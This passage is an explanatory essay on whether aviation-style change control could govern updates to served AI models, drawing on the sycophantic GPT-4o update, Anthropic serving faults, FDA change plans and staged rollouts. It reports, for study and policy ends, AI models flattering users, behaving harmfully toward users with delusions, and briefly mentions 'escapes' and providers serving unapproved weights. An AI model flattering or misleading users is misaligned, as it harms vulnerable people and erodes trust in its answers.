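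In the United States, California's law is already in force, but New York and Illinois can't enforce theirs until they take effect in January 2027. Virkkunen said that several US states were also investigating the escapes.

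## Could aircraft-style change control work for served models?

None of these laws requires an AI company to get permission before changing a model, whereas Boeing and Airbus need approval for every major change to an aircraft. The table compares the two practices as of late 2026.

| | Certified aircraft | Served model |
|---|---|---|
| What needs approval | The design, including each software version | Whatever the provider's own process covers |
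| How the company classes a change | Minor or major, by its effect on airworthiness | By its own test, mostly of dangerous abilities |
| Who approves it | The aviation authority, or company staff working under its rules | The provider |
| Which tests the company repeats | Those for everything the change could affect | Those the provider chooses |
| Who hears about it | The authority, for major changes; every operator, if there is a safety problem | Readers of the release notes, or nobody |
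| How quickly it reaches users | Aircraft by aircraft, as airlines install it | Everyone within two days, for the GPT-4o update of April 2025 |
| How the company reverses it | Airlines reload an approved older version, which took about three days for most of the affected A320s | The provider restores the old version, which took about a day for GPT-4o |

AI companies can also be quicker to act on a fault. OpenAI began restoring the old GPT-4o four days after it started the rollout, while Airbus and the authorities acted 29 days after the JetBlue incident. The comparison is a little unfair to Airbus, because a single aircraft's sudden dip is much harder to interpret than thousands of screenshots of a chatbot flattering people.

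### The GPT-4o update under aviation rules

Under aviation's rules, OpenAI would first have had to class the April update as minor or major. Major would have been correct, because a minor change must have no appreciable effect on how the product operates, and OpenAI had told users to expect a more proactive model. But OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so it might have classed it as minor, and a company with EASA's approval to sign off its own minor changes could then have gone ahead.

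Engineers would then have analysed what the change could affect. The update included a new reward based on users' ratings, and OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. A careful analysis should have connected the two, although a hurried one might not have.

Auditors would most likely have stopped the update at the next step, when they compare the requirements with the tests. Under DO-178C, the aviation software standard, every requirement must lead to a test (Zietsman, 2026, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*). OpenAI's Model Spec told models not to be sycophantic, but no launch test covered that instruction. An auditor could have found the gap by reading the two lists, without talking to the model, and would probably have found it before GPT-4o's first release in May 2024.

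OpenAI would then have had to write the test, and HH, the flattering version, would have had to fail it. If the old version flattered users on 10% of the test prompts and HH did so on 15%, OpenAI would have needed about 700 prompts per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is a small test for a company of its size, but someone would still have had to decide that 15% was too high.

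An independent reviewer might also have taken the expert testers' doubts more seriously than managers who had seen good user ratings, but only if the reviewer had heard about those doubts. Boeing never sent the FAA any certification documents describing MCAS's greater power, and the discussion of HH in an OpenAI Slack channel may never have reached a formal report either.

### Who wants aviation-style rules?

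*Certified Safe* (2024) has one of the most detailed proposals, modelled on the FAA's type certificate. A US agency would approve each very large model before release and would have full access to its weights. If the developer fine-tuned the model during approval, it would have to repeat a large, representative sample of the tests. After release, a developer that wanted to fine-tune the model to fix a safety problem would notify the agency and keep the service running. Some tests would be repeated if the change was significant enough.

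The proposal describes several of its problems as "deep", meaning that they need much more work. One is that a company might get one model approved and then serve another. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars that reduced their emissions only during laboratory tests. Approval would therefore need proof of which weights are running, such as the signed reports that secure chips can produce.

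In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for regulation modelled on the FAA. He wants outside experts to test the most powerful models and the government to be able to block or reverse a release. But this power would cover only the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make those three risks worse. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay would require a new system card only when a model is materially more capable in one of these areas or has materially weaker safeguards.

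Neither a more flattering GPT-4o nor the Claude Code changes that Anthropic made that spring would have met either condition. The narrow scope has a good reason behind it, since Amodei wants safeguards against political favouritism, and an agency with the power to reject a chatbot's personality could also use it to reject the chatbot's politics. But the best-known proposal to copy the FAA would therefore do little about the kind of update that has caused most of the trouble so far.

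Others want to borrow only parts of the system. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that aviation's principles of documentation, clear responsibility and independent validation suit AI, though its technical standards may not. Zietsman goes further and rejects applying DO-178C to AI systems at all. He would apply its principles only to the documents that govern those systems, such as system prompts, which stay the same until somebody edits them.

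### The case for stricter control

OpenAI tested the parts of the April update separately and also evaluated the combined model before launch. Its mistake was having no test for the fault that the combination produced.

Slow drift is a better argument for aviation's methods. Suppose a company lets each update raise the share of prompts on which the model flatters users by up to two percentage points. Five updates could each pass and together raise that share by ten points. The FAA guards against this kind of buildup by considering relevant earlier changes together, and an AI company could do so by comparing every update with the same fixed version. GPT-4o may have drifted in this way, since Altman blamed the last couple of updates for its flattery. If so, a test that compared the latest update, HH, only with the version before it would have missed part of the decline.

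Aircraft change control also protects passengers. They don't choose the software in the flight computers, so an authority checks it for them. ChatGPT's users couldn't refuse the April update, and nobody outside OpenAI had checked it for them. The case for outside checks is much weaker for developers who use the API, because they can pin a snapshot and test the next one before switching.

DO-178C sets the level of checking by how much harm a failure could cause, and a wrong answer at a shop's returns desk would rank near the bottom of its scale. But someone who has stopped taking their medication might be using the same model, so a provider can't set the level of checking based on the shop alone.

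### The objections

The most serious objection is that nobody can specify everything a chatbot should do. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that aviation engineers must connect each function to a documented requirement, while a trained model learns statistical patterns that nobody wrote down. An EASA report quoted by Zietsman states that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic."

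Aviation hasn't solved this problem for its own AI. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that EASA was still moving towards specific requirements. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review of ways to certify machine learning, which found that no single method was enough at every level of risk. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), by contrast, treats DO-178 as proof that regulators can set verifiable safety thresholds for very complex systems. But it also notes that engineers can check ordinary code against strict requirements in a way they can't check a neural network, so the success of DO-178 doesn't prove much about models.

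Change control can work with less than a full specification, because comparing two versions is easier than certifying one. A company can check whether the new version flatters people more than the old one without defining the perfect reply. It still needs agreed tests and limits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of the federal rules that OpenAI proposed that year, finds that the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors on which the rules depend mostly don't exist yet.

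Engineers also can't confine the effects of new weights to one part of a model and retest only that part, as they can with aircraft software. Fine-tuning on one subject can change a model's answers on any other, so in principle engineers would have to rerun every test after each update.

Retesting after each update makes testing more expensive, but *Certified Safe* notes that many automated tests cost a lot to design and little to repeat. Work by human testers is harder to repeat every month. A company could reserve it for larger updates, as long as it doesn't assume the old findings still apply. Zietsman describes a useful rule from DO-330, the aviation standard for tools used to check software. When a tool changes, its approval lapses, except for the parts that an impact analysis shows are still valid. Under the same rule, a safety result for one AI checkpoint would not carry over to the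 next until the company had shown why it should.

Security fixes can't always wait for tests. If people discover a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, others can use it for as long as the fix is under review. Aviation authorities can issue an emergency directive without consultation. An AI company could likewise deploy an urgent fix first and finish the tests within, say, two weeks. It would need to record why the fix was urgent, because otherwise it would soon start labeling routine updates as urgent too.

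The ability to release and roll back quickly is a fair argument against heavy testing beforehand when people notice faults quickly. But finding a fault often takes much longer than reversing it. Anthropic's 2025 routing fault lasted 30 days before the company deployed a fix, and the Claude Code caching bug lasted 15 days. A fast rollback didn't help until the engineers knew what to roll back, and it can't undo what users did on the model's advice.

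Finally, delay can do harm. Between August and October 2025, the model behind gpt-5-chat-latest went from mostly harmful to mostly helpful behaviour towards simulated users with delusions. If OpenAI had needed a six-month approval for each change, the August model would have stayed in service into 2026. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost of reassessment often leads medical device manufacturers in the EU to sell devices whose AI model never changes, even though its accuracy may decline as patients and clinical practice change.

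This is a strong argument against slow approval, but a much weaker one against tests that take a few days. Companies expect almost every update to be an improvement, as OpenAI did with HH, so a faster route for safety improvements would need evidence of the improvement and a check that nothing else had got worse.

### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI can submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with its original application. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes listed in it without a new application for each. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. *Regulating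 digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* adds that the manufacturer has to set the pass marks in advance.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve made under such a plan. The program helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease that it identifies) and specificity (the share of people without it that it clears). The developers kept the patients in the final test separate from those in the training data. They also had to confirm that the new version wasn't meaningfully worse than the old one for any of the patient groups they checked.

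Few manufacturers had used these plans by 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports them for 28 of the 168 AI-enabled devices (16.7%) that the FDA authorised that year. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. The share may have grown since the FDA published its current guidance in August 2025.

The main limit is that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some modifications still require a new application. Plans also suit products with one measurable job, such as Fibresolve, which is used to identify a particular disease. ChatGPT has no single job to measure, because people ask it for things as different as tax advice and poems.

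A plan could still have helped with GPT-4o. Suppose OpenAI had written one in 2024 that allowed fresher data and better memory, as long as each version passed a fixed set of tests. If the plan hadn't listed users' ratings as a reward signal, adding them would have required a separate review, even though OpenAI expected the effect to be subtle. The change in training would have triggered that review, so no one would have needed to measure the flattery first. A vaguer plan that allowed "improvements to training" would not have required the review.

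### Different tests for different changes

A provider doesn't need a regulator to grade its changes by risk. It could use a scheme like this one:

| Type of change | Check before release | Incident it might have caught |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt or default setting | A broad set of tests on every affected model, and a second reviewer | Claude Code's length limit, April 2026 |
| Serving software | Comparison with exact calculations, on every type of chip and at many batch sizes | The dropped tokens on Anthropic's TPU servers, August 2025 |
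| New weights | All behaviour tests, against a fixed reference version | The GPT-4o update, if the tests had covered sycophancy |
| Urgent safety fix | A short test, with the full set afterwards | None of the incidents described here |

The evidence that change control would work is strongest for system prompts, because a wider set of tests revealed the harm from Claude Code's length limit. If Anthropic had run those tests first, it would probably not have released the change. Anthropic has since built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and has told its developers to limit any change meant for one model to that model. That rule alone would have spared users of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, because Anthropic had written the length limit for Opus 4.7.

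A second reviewer helps only if employees can't bypass the review, as someone did at xAI in May 2025. The software that deploys a prompt should block any edit that a second person hasn't approved.

### Releasing a change slowly

If OpenAI had given HH to 1% of its users for a week, it would have reached about 5 million people instead of 500 million. By OpenAI's later estimate, about 3,500 of them, instead of 350,000, would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania. Five million people would almost certainly still have been enough to produce the same embarrassing screenshots.

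A staged release would also have limited the reach of the faulty o4-mini update of June 2025. OpenAI's monitoring detected the problem in less than a week, so releasing the update to only 1% of users for the first week would have spared nearly everyone.

But releasing to a small group first protects other users only if somebody is measuring the right thing. OpenAI tried HH on a small group first, and those users liked it. Anthropic's routing fault was a kind of accidental staged release. It affected few requests for more than three weeks, but the company didn't recognise the problem before it became much worse.

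The same is true of waiting periods, such as the longer trials that Anthropic now promises for risky changes. More time might have exposed the caching bug if employees had used the public version and left their sessions open. It would not have exposed the length limit, which had already gone through weeks of testing. With HH, a week's delay would at least have given the Model Behavior team time to raise its concerns with whoever was making the decision.

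### Telling users what changed

In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) argue that a company shouldn't announce every change, because users would get too many trivial notices. They also oppose announcing nothing, since people learn over time when to trust a system and an update can make that knowledge wrong. They propose that the company track several measures of how well the system works, set a threshold for each, and tell users about any change that crosses a threshold, with different notices for different groups. A doctor might need one sentence about less reliable results in older patients, while an auditor would want the figures.

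A public record of this kind would have shortened several incidents. If OpenAI had automatically published the value of each setting, a subscriber could have spotted the accidental cut to GPT-5.2 Thinking's Extended setting on the first day. The customer who spent hours searching their own code after Google redirected Gemini 2.5 Pro could have found the cause in a minute. A record can't list a fault that the company doesn't know about, but even then a dated list of changes gives investigators somewhere to start. It might have helped Anthropic connect the jump in complaints in August 2025 with a traffic change made the same day.

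Companies may be reluctant to write honest entries if customers can use them in court. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a proposal by the researcher Chatzipanagiotis to add two aviation principles to the EU's rules on AI incidents: separating reports from legal liability, and having an independent body investigate. This might produce franker reports than OpenAI's release notes, which mostly list improvements. The protection should cover only the report, so a customer who suffered a loss could still sue over the fault.

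### Keeping a stable version

A provider could also offer one version that it promises to support for about two years, changing it only to fix security and safety problems. OpenAI's dated API snapshots come close to this, and the first GPT-4o snapshot lasted 29 months. Google offered nothing similar to customers who had built on its March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. With a supported version, the team that wrote reports for survivors of rape could have kept a working product while it tested the May model.

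ChatGPT's users would gain the most because they can't pin a model version. If they had been able to choose a stable version in April 2025, those who did would not have received the HH update. Six months' notice of GPT-4o's retirement would also have been kinder to the people who lost it with about two weeks' warning.

Stable versions are expensive to serve, and they preserve old faults along with old strengths. If OpenAI had offered a stable version of ChatGPT in the spring of 2025, it might well have been GG, the March version, which was itself too flattering. OpenAI would then have had to correct it, and some users who had chosen it for its warmth would have complained that the stable version had changed.
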